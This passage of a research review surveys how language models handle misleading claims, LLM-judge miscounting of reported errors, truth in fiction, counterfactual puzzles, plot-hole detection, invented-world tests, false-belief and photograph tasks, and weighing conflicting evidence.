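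This was a hard test of resistance. When a model had the right answer, the source always proposed the wrong option that the model found most plausible. The model also had to answer with just a letter, so it could not report what the document claimed and disagree with it.

Further training on a mixture of helpful and misleading claims raised Qwen3-8B's adherence from 0.18 to 0.67 but lowered its deference from 0.92 to 0.65. The model became better at telling the claims apart, but also less likely to accept correct ones. Telling a version of the same model to rely only on its own knowledge raised adherence less, from 0.45 to 0.57, without making it less likely to accept correct claims.

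### When a judge counts reports as errors

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade the output of others. In a common test for *hallucination*, the production of false statements, a judge model receives a list of facts and must identify which of them a text contradicts. This works reasonably well when the text contains only its author's claims, but models that work together often report what the others said.

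Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this problem in their own research. Three agents based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a trip together. One planned each day, one handled bookings, and one advised on matters such as the weather. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. The agents worked separately in one condition and received everything their teammates wrote in the other. The hallucination rate, which is the average share of six facts that the judge found a text to contradict, rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents shared their texts. Rodrigues first concluded that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

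A planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has identified the error and avoided it. The judge still counted this statement because its instructions were to count any statement incompatible with a fact.

Rodrigues then had three models from different companies label each of the six facts in 1,832 saved texts. The labels distinguished a wrong value that the text asserts from one that it only attributes to another source. If H_A is the rate of asserted errors and H_T the rate of attributed ones, a judge that counts every mention measures H_M = H_A + H_T. The effect of sharing texts splits in the same way:

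| Measure | Change when agents share their texts |
|---|---|
| Asserted errors (H_A) | −0.021 |
| Attributed errors (H_T) | +0.220 |
| All mentions (H_M) | +0.200 |

The change in asserted errors is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The booking agent's teammates wrote 50 texts after seeing its messages. The judges found that 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave only the right destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

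The wrong destination affects two of the six facts, the city and the airport, and the teammates write five of every eight texts that the judge sees. If all of them report the error and none believes it, the score still rises by (2/6) × (5/8), or about 0.208, which is the maximum distortion. Their reports on these two facts raised the observed score by 0.204.

Counting mentions can also hide improvements. The booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 96 percent of its texts when it worked alone and in 80 percent when it could read its teammates' messages. In the remaining 20 percent, it described the conflict instead. A judge that counts mentions gives both kinds of text the same score, so a developer relying on it would have no reason to prefer the agent that describes the conflict. The judge would also give agents that ignore their teammates' errors a better score than agents that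 point them out.

The original judge model may not have mixed up who said what. The three new models could distinguish reports from assertions, and when Rodrigues counted both kinds of label, their results largely matched the original score. The problem therefore came mostly from the wording of the original question, which did not require the model to make that distinction.

This evidence comes from one system with 13 invented scenarios, and the main comparison uses 25 trials without sharing and only 10 with it. The agents' instructions also included pointing out discrepancies, which encourages reporting. No person has yet checked the judges' labels. In the same system with Llama agents, 2 of 40 texts from teammates asserted the wrong destination, so teammates sometimes adopt it.

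Rodrigues's later runs gave mixed results. With 40 new trials in each condition, the change in asserted errors was −0.051 if two Claude judges had to agree on an error and +0.016 if either was enough. Attributed errors still rose after Rodrigues removed the instructions to point out discrepancies. When the agents were based on the newer Claude Opus 5.5, sharing reduced asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018 by one judge's count, in 16 trials per condition. These experiments show that a judge can misclassify reports as hallucinations often enough to reverse a study's conclusion. Measuring how often this happens would require applying the same labels to other developers' systems and having people check the labels.

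## How real-world knowledge enters fictional and counterfactual situations

No story states everything, so readers fill the gaps with facts about the real world. If a story begins "Anna's cup was made of sugar, and she filled it with hot tea", most readers expect the cup to dissolve, because real sugar dissolves in hot tea. They also set aside the fact that real cups hold tea. But they don't assume that the saucer is made of sugar too, because a premise about the cup gives them no reason to.

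Readers and language models can let real-world knowledge override the premise and conclude that the sugar cup holds tea like any other cup. They can also apply the premise too widely and conclude that the saucer dissolves as well. Most of the texts about coloured cups avoided these errors by stating every colour that a question asked for.

### What is true in a story beyond its text

Later work still starts from the account the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Truth in fiction* (1978). He treats "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". The added phrase directs the reader to other possible worlds, much like "possibly" or "Anna believes". The relevant worlds are those where somebody tells the same story as known fact instead of making it up.

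Many worlds fit any story. The simplest rule would count a claim as true in the story if it holds in all of them, but that brings in too little real-world knowledge. Badura and Berto show the problem with *Wuthering Heights* in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*. The text doesn't describe Heathcliff's clothes when he and Catherine meet for the last time. He is dressed as a circus clown in some of the worlds that fit the text, so under this rule it isn't true in the story that he is dressed as a gentleman.

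Lewis therefore gives priority to the worlds that differ least from some background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) sets out his two main analyses, which use different backgrounds. Let F be the set of worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact, and let d(*w*, *v*) rank how much world *v* differs from world *w*. A claim A is true in the story under each analysis if:

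- **Analysis 1:** some world *v* in F where A is true has d(actual world, *v*) < d(actual world, *u*) for every world *u* in F where A is not true.
- **Analysis 2:** the same comparison favours A when *w* replaces the actual world, for every world *w* in which all the overt beliefs of the story's original community are true.

Lewis calls a belief *overt* in a community when nearly all members hold it, nearly all think that the others hold it, and so on.

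Analysis 1 handles the sugar cup well. A world where the cup dissolves differs from ours in having a sugar cup. A world where the cup holds tea must also have sugar that survives hot water, and a world where the saucer is sugar too includes a change that isn't in the story. In the closest worlds, therefore, the cup doesn't hold tea and the saucer isn't made of sugar.

The two analyses disagree about "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim along a bell rope. Many readers think Arthur Conan Doyle had Russell's viper in mind. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes the zoologist Carl Gans, who pointed out that this viper is not a constrictor and can't make the movements needed to climb a rope. On Analysis 1, facts about real snakes belong to the background, so Holmes got the case wrong. On Analysis 2 he was right, because Doyle's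 readers had no shared belief that ruled out the snake climbing the rope. Most people would say Holmes solved the case, which favours Analysis 2.

Analysis 1 also imports trivia. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs at the battle of Austerlitz, that is true in the Holmes stories too. Analysis 2 excludes the hairs because nobody had a belief about how many there were, but it imports the false beliefs of the author's community. This seems acceptable for a medieval tale, in which one may want to say that the Sun circles the Earth. It is much less acceptable for a novel that Badura and Berto imagine, written in Nazi Germany by an opponent of the regime. Analysis 2 would make its Jewish hero a lesser human being than its Nazi villain, because the author's community openly believed such things.

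Genre conventions cause trouble for both analyses. If a typical zombie story doesn't describe how zombies move, readers assume that they stumble, although they can't infer this from zoology or from what people commonly believe about the real world. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested that readers combine stories as historians combine sources. They can infer that a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire partly because dragons in other stories do. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, argues that Lewis's account survives the standard objections if developed this way. Kendall Walton formulated principles close to the two analyses, but he regards them as rules of thumb and doubts that any single principle covers every story.

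A language model can draw on all these backgrounds because its training text includes modern zoology, old errors and many zombie stories. Choosing the right background for the story is difficult.

### Stories that contradict themselves

Doyle gave Dr Watson one war wound, but put it in his shoulder in one story and his leg in another. No possible world contains a single wound in both places, so nobody in any possible world could tell all the stories as known fact. Lewis's original definitions would therefore make every claim true in the stories taken together.

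Lewis handles an inconsistent fiction by dividing it into consistent fragments and working out what is true in each. Under the *method of intersection*, a claim is true in the whole fiction only if it is true in every fragment, so it is not true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder, nor that it is in his leg. Under the *method of union*, which Lewis came to prefer, truth in one fragment is enough. Both claims are then true, but it is not true that Watson has wounds in both places. Readers who accept this cannot combine truths from different fragments, even by joining them with "and".

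Dividing a story into consistent fragments works for an author's slip but not for a deliberate contradiction. In Graham Priest's story *Sylvan's Box*, the narrator opens a box that is empty and also has a small figurine in it. No consistent fragment includes both facts, yet the contradiction is the point of the story. Badura and Berto add *impossible worlds*, which represent impossible things as being so. They also treat reading as a kind of make-believe belief revision, in which the text changes how plausible the reader finds different worlds.

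Lewis left open another puzzle, about an Australian song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he excels at everything. Dave is lying in the song's story, but every boast is true in the story he tells. Lewis couldn't explain how pretending to be a man who is pretending differs from simply pretending to be the man Dave describes. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for nested pictures and beliefs, which shows how a model can keep two stated colours apart, but not how it should assign unstated facts to Dave's life or to his boasts.

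### When real-world knowledge overrides the premise

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on false statements about where famous people live, with 1,404 items in each of 13 languages. One prompt told the model to answer from "the given fact", stated that George Washington lives in India, and asked which country he lives in. Llama-3-70B apologised, called the fact incorrect and answered that he lived in the United States.

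The models made this mistake more often in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, the tested languages that use the Latin alphabet. The models also recalled real facts relatively well in these languages. Aggarwal and colleagues infer a trade-off between recalling facts and following a context that contradicts them, and cite earlier work by Wu and colleagues (2023) on the difficulty of counterfactual tasks. Such a link is plausible, because a model can't override a premise with a fact it fails to recall. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recall from that of the shared alphabet, and it doesn't show that improving one ability damages the other.

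The reply about Washington may also be a misplaced correction. The prompt presented something false as a fact, without opening with "suppose" or "in this story". The model may have checked the claim instead of doing the task, as with "I believe" in the tests by Nguyen and Salim. Putting the same statement in an explicit story would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another mistake in the same study is harder to explain as a correction. The text stated that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, and the question was who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B answered that Li Wei is a Chinese name and that neither man lives in Russia. The prompt didn't identify a real Li Wei whose address could have been in the model's training data, so a general association between names and countries was enough to override the text.

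The problem can affect grading too. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a judge, it rejected another model's answer that Catherine the Great lives in India, although this was correct under the premise. They used a different model for the final scores.

Real-world knowledge also influences the stories models write. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, for short stories in which a given statement is true. For the statement that unicorns exist, the models wrote stories in which nobody believes in unicorns until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. None of the models wrote about a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals, although their stories do satisfy the request, and a discovery makes an easy plot.

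### Familiar problems with one changed condition

A premise can also conflict with a solution that appears many times in a model's training data. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese test called RoR-Bench by changing a few words in well-known puzzles and school exercises. In one original problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour, so they meet after 300 / (60 + 70), or about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

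Seventeen people collected and rewrote the problems, and others checked that each new version had only one reasonable answer. To test whether the models had taken the changes for typing errors, the researchers added an instruction stating that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. The table shows the percentage of the 158 text problems that each model solved, averaged over five attempts.

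| Model | Original | Changed | Original, read literally | Changed, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

Changing the problems lowered scores by an average of 52 points across all the models. The instruction recovered only about five of those points, so a tendency to correct typing errors explains little of the drop. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not clearly better at the changed problems. Many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than one in ten of the unsolvable problems.

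The study's design partly explains the size of the drop. The researchers chose original problems that leading models could already solve, but they did not filter the changed versions in this way, and those versions also needed a different method. Some drop was therefore likely even without recitation. However, the design does not fully explain answers that follow the old method step by step, as when o1 calculated a meeting time for cars that were driving apart.

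The scores come from early 2025, and the George Washington and unicorn tests used even older models, so these results don't measure how well current systems follow a premise.

### When a premise spreads too far

The literal-reading instruction caused roughly the opposite mistake. It lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9 to 44.4. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. When a problem asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of "fairness" and refused to give a definite answer. The instruction was meant to keep models to the stated conditions, but it also led them to discard background assumptions that the problem needed.

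*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. A user says that a country called Freedonia is on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. A retrieved document says that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model nevertheless accepts the user's false premise about the actual world, names the capital as Freedstadt and gives the country two million people. The example doesn't show how often this error happens.

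Measuring whether a model applies a fictional premise too broadly requires questions about things the premise shouldn't change. After a story about a cup made of sugar, a tester would ask about the saucer as well as the cup. Questions about the cup alone can't detect the error, because a model that treated everything on the table as sugar would still answer them correctly.

When one fact in a story changes, it isn't always obvious what else should change. If a writer changes a character's nationality, the character may need a new name, but the weather and the plot can probably stay the same. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) faced this problem when they used a model to rewrite stories around one altered fact. They discarded versions with more than five changes, because each further edit made a reasoning error more likely.

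### Finding plot holes

Ahuja and colleagues were producing these rewrites to test whether models can detect a *continuity error*, a contradiction of something that a story has already established. Their definition uses Lewis's idea of truth in fiction. If 𝓕 is the set of claims that a story *f* makes, the claim φ is a continuity error when

isTrue(*f*, 𝓕 without φ) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, not φ).

The rest of the story implies that φ is false. An expanded version adds beliefs that readers bring to the story, since many contradictions depend on them. For example, if a cup made of sugar is still full of hot tea an hour after Anna fills it, this is a plot hole only for readers who assume that sugar dissolves in the story as it does in the real world.

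The researchers made stories with plot holes in five steps:

1. GPT-4o divided a story into three acts and listed facts from the first act, keeping those of moderate importance to the plot.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the whole story with one of these facts reversed.
3. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. GPT-4o checked the altered lines, and they kept a story only if it found a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.
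5. At least three people judged whether the contradiction was real, and the majority decided.

People accepted about 70 percent of the stories that reached them. The final set has 207 stories with plot holes and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words each. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, struggled to tell the two kinds apart and to identify the conflicting sentences. On a second set of stories, averaging 2,703 words each, almost all models did about as well as guessing at detecting plot holes. Giving o1 and o3-mini more room to reason did not help and sometimes made them worse.

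The drop on longer stories suggests that models struggle partly because they have to find and compare two distant sentences. A model could know that sugar dissolves and still overlook the tea because it didn't connect the later scene to the first. The test doesn't separate knowledge of the world from the ability to connect scenes, so a low score could come from a failure of either.

Ahuja and colleagues also ran the plot hole detector that did best in their tests on stories that models had summarised or moved to a modern setting. It found plot holes over 50 percent more often in the summaries than in the human-written originals, and more than twice as often in the modern versions. The detector makes mistakes, and a summary can look inconsistent because it omits an explanation. The result for modern settings is more relevant here, since updating a fairy tale means changing some facts throughout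 and keeping the rest.

### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

To keep a story consistent, a model needs some idea of what can happen at all. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this in the activations of models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They used four categories, which the paper illustrates with ways of chilling a drink:

| Category | Chilling a drink using | Status |
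|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | Commonplace in our world |
| Improbable | snow | Possible but not commonplace |
| Impossible | fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | Makes no sense in any world |

The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed mainly in category, such as a probable and an impossible version of the same event. For each pair they subtracted one activation at the final full stop from the other, then averaged these differences to obtain a *modal difference vector*:

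*v* = average of (*r*₊ − *r*₋)

Here *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the activations for the two categories. They classified a new pair by checking which sentence's activation had the larger product with *v*.

The probability that a model gives to each sentence is a simpler measure than the vectors, but it can fail because probability also depends on wording. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat this measure for every pair of categories in the new datasets. Some of the test pairs were deliberately misleading. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a model can't separate them by vocabulary.

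The distinctions appeared in the same order as models grew, as training progressed and from earlier to later layers. The first separated inconceivable events from the rest, the second probable from impossible events, the third probable from improbable events, and the last improbable from impossible events. Detective stories depend on the last distinction, because readers accept an unlikely murder weapon but object when a snake does something no snake could do.

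The categories also partly match human judgement. People disagreed more about sentences that fell between the clusters in a model's activations. Changing activations along the vectors could steer what a model wrote, although Lepori and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

These categories apply to our own world, and the sentences come without a surrounding story. In a story about cold fire, chilling a drink with fire becomes possible and perhaps routine. To apply its knowledge correctly there, a model would have to recategorize that event without changing ordinary facts about ice and yesterday. Applying the vectors to the same sentence inside and outside such a story would show whether the activations change in this way. A similar question applies to signals of truth, as opposed to plausibility.

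### An answer that is right in one world and wrong in another

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on the world that it is supposed to describe. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose a definition that makes this dependence explicit. The person designing a test has to specify:

- a *reference world* W, which contains the possible states of affairs, the history of the interaction and the rules that constrain them
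- a *view function* V, which determines what part of that world the model can see
- a *conflict policy* P, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree

Together these determine whether each claim *c* is true, false or unknown for an input *x*. If C(*y*) is the set of claims in an answer *y*, the answer is a hallucination relative to W and P if and only if

T(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in C(*y*).

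Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination in a summarisation test, where the passage is the reference world and overrides outside knowledge, so a grader who extracts the claim "Holmes has no address" must mark it false. The claim is true and the answer is correct in a test of general knowledge, where the actual world is the reference and its facts override the passage.

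| Claim | If the passage is the reference | If the actual world is the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes has no address. | False | True |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. | True | False |

The word "real" in the model's reply complicates this verdict, because "Holmes has no real address" is explicitly about the actual world and doesn't contradict the story. A strict grader could therefore say that the reply is true but doesn't answer the question. Liu and colleagues require claim extraction to keep expressions such as "likely", so that a cautious statement doesn't become an unqualified one. Expressions that name a frame need to be kept too, because without them a judge can count reported errors as asserted ones, as Rodrigues's judge did.

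The definition doesn't determine which world a test should use, but with it, two researchers who disagree about Holmes can see that they chose different worlds instead of arguing about the facts. In ordinary conversation, a model is rarely told the conflict policy. It has to infer from the question and the setting whether the user wants an answer about Holmes in the stories or about the actual London.

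### Testing models in invented worlds

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by specifying the world completely. Their three environments are simple grids with rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of software tasks on a Linux computer. For example, a program can compute the right answers from the state of each grid, without a human or another model as judge.

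The chess positions come from real puzzles, but the program plays 14 random legal moves before asking a question, so background knowledge of familiar sequences is of little help. Some grids contain signs or notice boards that contradict what the model has observed, and the rule in these cases is that the model's own observations take precedence.

The table gives error rates in the grids for some of the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are newer than any model in the premise tests above.

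| Model | All questions | Reading the current scene | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 6.4% | 1.7% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 10.0% | 29.0% |

The best models described the scene almost perfectly, but wrongly predicted the effects of fire, floods or pressure plates about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Extended thinking made Claude Opus 4.6 better at reading the scene but worse at predicting these effects. Models can describe an invented world accurately and still draw the wrong conclusions from its rules.

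Part of the difficulty came from the notices. Liu and colleagues report that models consistently relied on signs and boards rather than on their own direct observations. Here the models let one part of the text override another that should have had priority, whereas in the reply about George Washington, stored knowledge overrode the text. The harder cause-and-effect levels combine misleading notices with complicated physics, so the totals in the last column don't separate errors caused by trusting a notice from errors in calculating where the water would go.

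## What happens when the thing described changes or goes by two names

A notice can contradict the facts because it was wrong from the start, like the misleading signs in HalluWorld's grids, or because the facts have changed since somebody wrote it. Photographs and beliefs can also go out of date. Suppose Anna photographs a blue cup and leaves the room, and Ben then paints the cup red. The photograph still shows a blue cup, and Anna still believes the cup is blue. A text doesn't need to state either fact, because a reader can infer both from the order of events and what Anna could see.

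Names raise a similar difficulty, because Anna may not realise that two descriptions belong to the same cup.

### Photographs and false beliefs in children

In the standard *false-belief task*, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. A child then has to say where the first character will look for it. Young children often name the new location, although the first character has no way of knowing that the object was moved.

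Zaitchik (1990), in *When representations conflict with reality*, replaced the absent character in the false-belief task with a camera. The child watches an adult photograph a scene. While the picture develops, the adult changes the scene, for instance by swapping one toy for another. The child has to say what the photograph shows without having seen it. Zaitchik found this task as difficult for children as the false-belief task. It should have been easier if children failed the false-belief task only because they didn't yet understand minds, so the result suggested a general problem with anything that represents the world differently from how it is now.

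Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, gave three- and four-year-olds matched versions of the photograph and false-belief tasks. The tasks were again equally difficult on average, but children's results on one did not correlate substantially with their results on the other. Children did better at the photograph task when the experimenters drew their attention to the back of the photo, but drawing their attention to the person with the false belief did not help.

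Perner and colleagues conclude that the tasks are difficult for different reasons. In the photograph task, children confuse the scene in the picture with the scene in front of them, so they answer a question about the wrong one. In the belief task, they have to understand that somebody is representing the actual scene and getting it wrong. This fits the fact that Anna's photograph accurately shows the cup as it was, whereas her belief is about the cup as it is now, and is false.

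The lack of a correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because it could also mean that a test was too short to measure individual children reliably. The result with the back of the photo is better evidence, because the same sort of help worked for one task but not the other.

A language model could fail in either way. It could know what the photograph shows but answer about the actual cup, which would be a failure to select the right frame. Or it could select the right frame but fill it with the wrong colour, because it did not work out what the camera or Anna had recorded. (For beliefs, the lookback that Prakash and colleagues traced is one way of working this out.)

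### Early results on photographs

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, tested GPT-4 and three GPT-3.5 models on 16 photograph scenarios and 16 belief scenarios adapted from brain-imaging experiments. In one photograph scenario, a traffic camera photographs a black car, and by the next day the car is red. The question is whether the picture shows a black car. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers also tested 125 people, who were right 86 percent of the time about photographs and 87 percent about beliefs.

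Accuracy on the photograph scenarios rose with each newer model, up to GPT-4, though the paper gives these scores only in a graph. On beliefs, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the original ChatGPT model, did worse than its two predecessors, often replying that the scenario did not contain enough information. GPT-4 scored 79 percent.

The researchers then added two solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy on beliefs rose from about 50 to 91 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from about 63 to 83 percent for Davinci-3, and to 100 percent for GPT-4. Solved examples about photographs also helped with belief scenarios that the models had failed, which suggests the examples mainly encouraged the models to reason in steps. However, this comparison used only four scenarios for GPT-4 and six for Davinci-3.

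The photograph scenarios are a less direct test than Zaitchik's. Eleven of the 16 questions ask about a record, such as a photo, map, painting or label. The other five ask about the actual state, as in "Is the house currently one story?" A model that always described the present would get only those five right, but one that always described the earlier state would get 12 right, or 75 percent, without distinguishing records from reality. A fairer test would ask about both the record and the actual state in every scene, and give credit only when both answers were correct.

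No recent published test of language models seems to use only outdated photographs, so the 2023 scores apply only to models from that time. Newer evidence about things that change comes mostly from stories about beliefs.

### Changing one detail in a familiar story

False-belief stories appear in many textbooks and papers, so a language model can learn the usual answer from its training data. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had concluded from such stories that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed, to check whether it was repeating learned answers.

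In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate and John would expect the cat to be in the basket. Each alteration below should change the model's prediction for the altered story, but the prediction stayed the same.

| Alteration | Predicted belief | Probability |
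|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent. | Sam: chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read. | Sam: chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn. | Sam: chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself. | Sam: chocolate | 87% |
| The containers are transparent. | John: the original container | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around. | John: on the basket | 97% |
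| Mark phones John to tell him that he is going to move the cat. | John: in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat. | Mark: in the basket | 99% |

Models showed a similar pattern on school problems with one changed condition, where they followed the familiar solution. But GPT-3.5 was somewhat sensitive to the changes. When the bag was transparent and the text said that Sam was delighted because she loves eating what she has found, the model favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58 to 36 percent.

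Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers. The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts false beliefs only in stories written to produce them.

Some of the altered stories are less trivial than the title suggests. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, but the test sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" forces the model to name something. The version with the phone call still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take to mean that he doesn't know whether Mark carried out his plan. The model's failure on the last alteration is the hardest to excuse, because Mark moved the cat himself.

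### Beliefs or transparent bags?

To predict what Sam believes about a transparent bag, a model has to represent the fact that people can see through transparent plastic, apply it to Sam, and give what she sees priority over the label. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply to Ullman that attributes many of the errors to the models' limited knowledge of the physical world, since a model trained only on text has had no visual exposure to transparent bags.

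Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept part of this criticism. They point out that the altered stories make additional demands, and that people also do worse on them than on the originals, contrary to what earlier critics had assumed. Models still do significantly worse than people.

Hu and colleagues also note that written stories contain hints that a real scene wouldn't. Somebody watching Sam could ignore the label, but a reader assumes that the writer mentioned it for a reason. The label seems even more important if the text adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents. To separate these problems from a failure to understand beliefs, they recommend asking control questions for each additional demand and comparing results with people's measured scores. With the transparent bag, for example, a tester could also ask what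 Sam can see.

A later success on the same stories can also be misleading, because a company may have since trained its closed model on the published test items. The model could then answer them correctly without having become better at reasoning about beliefs. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend openly available models, whose weights don't change between tests.

Trott and colleagues used such models with stories other than the classic ones. They tested the effect of "thinks" and also whether a model's predictions depend on whether a character saw somebody move an object. The predictions did depend on this in 14 of the 41 models. On average, the 41 models were right 56.4 percent of the time. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold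 increase in model size. These are small and medium-sized open models, so the scores don't apply to the leading commercial systems.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same stories to follow OLMo 2 models through training. They added simple questions about the events, such as where an object was at the end and who had put it there. Models generally learned to answer these before they could predict beliefs, and answered them more accurately. Models predicted beliefs better than chance only if they were large enough and had been trained on a lot of text. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size.

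The researchers also asked about the character who had moved the object, much as Ullman had asked about Mark. This character always knows the new location, but OLMo 2 13B gave more probability to the old one when the other character had missed the move. One character's ignorance therefore affected the model's prediction about the other. The story had no transparent plastic, so that can't explain the error.

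The choice of verb also affected accuracy. Late in training, the same model suddenly became less accurate on "thinks" questions about characters who had watched the move, although those characters knew everything the reader did. It seems to have treated "thinks" as a sign of a false belief even when the story ruled one out. Training after the initial stage helped most when a character had missed the move and the text used "looks for" instead of "thinks".

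### What people can see

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares false-belief stories with many other tests of reasoning about people, using 8,513 items of 46 types in Chinese and English. Of the 22 models tested, the leading ones, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 percent overall. Scores on individual questions clustered between 90 and 100 percent for the types of task that earlier collections had used.

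Perception was by far the weakest category. These tasks test whether a model can work out what somebody else can observe, for example from another position in a room. The median score was about 20 percent, although the human annotators agreed on every answer. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the models probably favored particular wrong answers rather than choosing at random. GPT-5.1 scored 62 percent on a task about how seeing leads to knowing, compared with 96 percent on one about hidden emotions.

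This supports the view that Ullman's alterations expose a problem with inferring what people perceive as much as what they believe. The problem is still serious, because people base many of their beliefs on what they see. A model that can't work out what Anna saw will get her belief about the cup wrong, even if it handles stated beliefs perfectly.

The low scores may partly reflect the test format. Models had to answer immediately with a letter, without writing out their reasoning, and the 2023 results with solved examples and step-by-step instructions had shown that the format can make a large difference. One of the spatial tasks also reused a few layouts with different objects, so a model that misunderstood one layout would fail many items.

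### Photographs, logs and recordings as evidence

A photograph is useful evidence about the present only if a reader takes its date into account. If Anna's picture shows a blue cup and a later log entry records that Ben painted the cup red, the two don't conflict, and the cup is now red. If two records disagree about the same moment, the reader has to decide which one to trust.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on such decisions in 500 fictional worlds. The worlds contain observers whose reports disagree about something, such as where an object is or who has custody of it. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

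- **Track record:** how often an observer's earlier reports had proved correct, either seven times out of eight or four out of eight.
- **Quality:** whether a photograph, log, document or audio recording fully identified the thing in question or only part of the identifier was available.
- **Independence:** whether two reports came from separate observations or from the same one.
- **Time:** when the reported event happened, as distinct from where the report appeared in the text.

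They asked models to identify these features and, in separate conversations, to choose between the competing claims. To measure the influence of track records, they had one observer support claim A and the other support claim B, then exchanged their records:

effect = P(model chooses B, if B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B, if A's observer has the better record)

The table gives results for the 300 most closely controlled worlds. The first column of numbers shows accuracy, and the others show effects in percentage points. An effect of 100 means the model's answer always agrees with the better observer, and 0 means the records make no difference.

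| Model | Identifies the better observer | Track record | Quality | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
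| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

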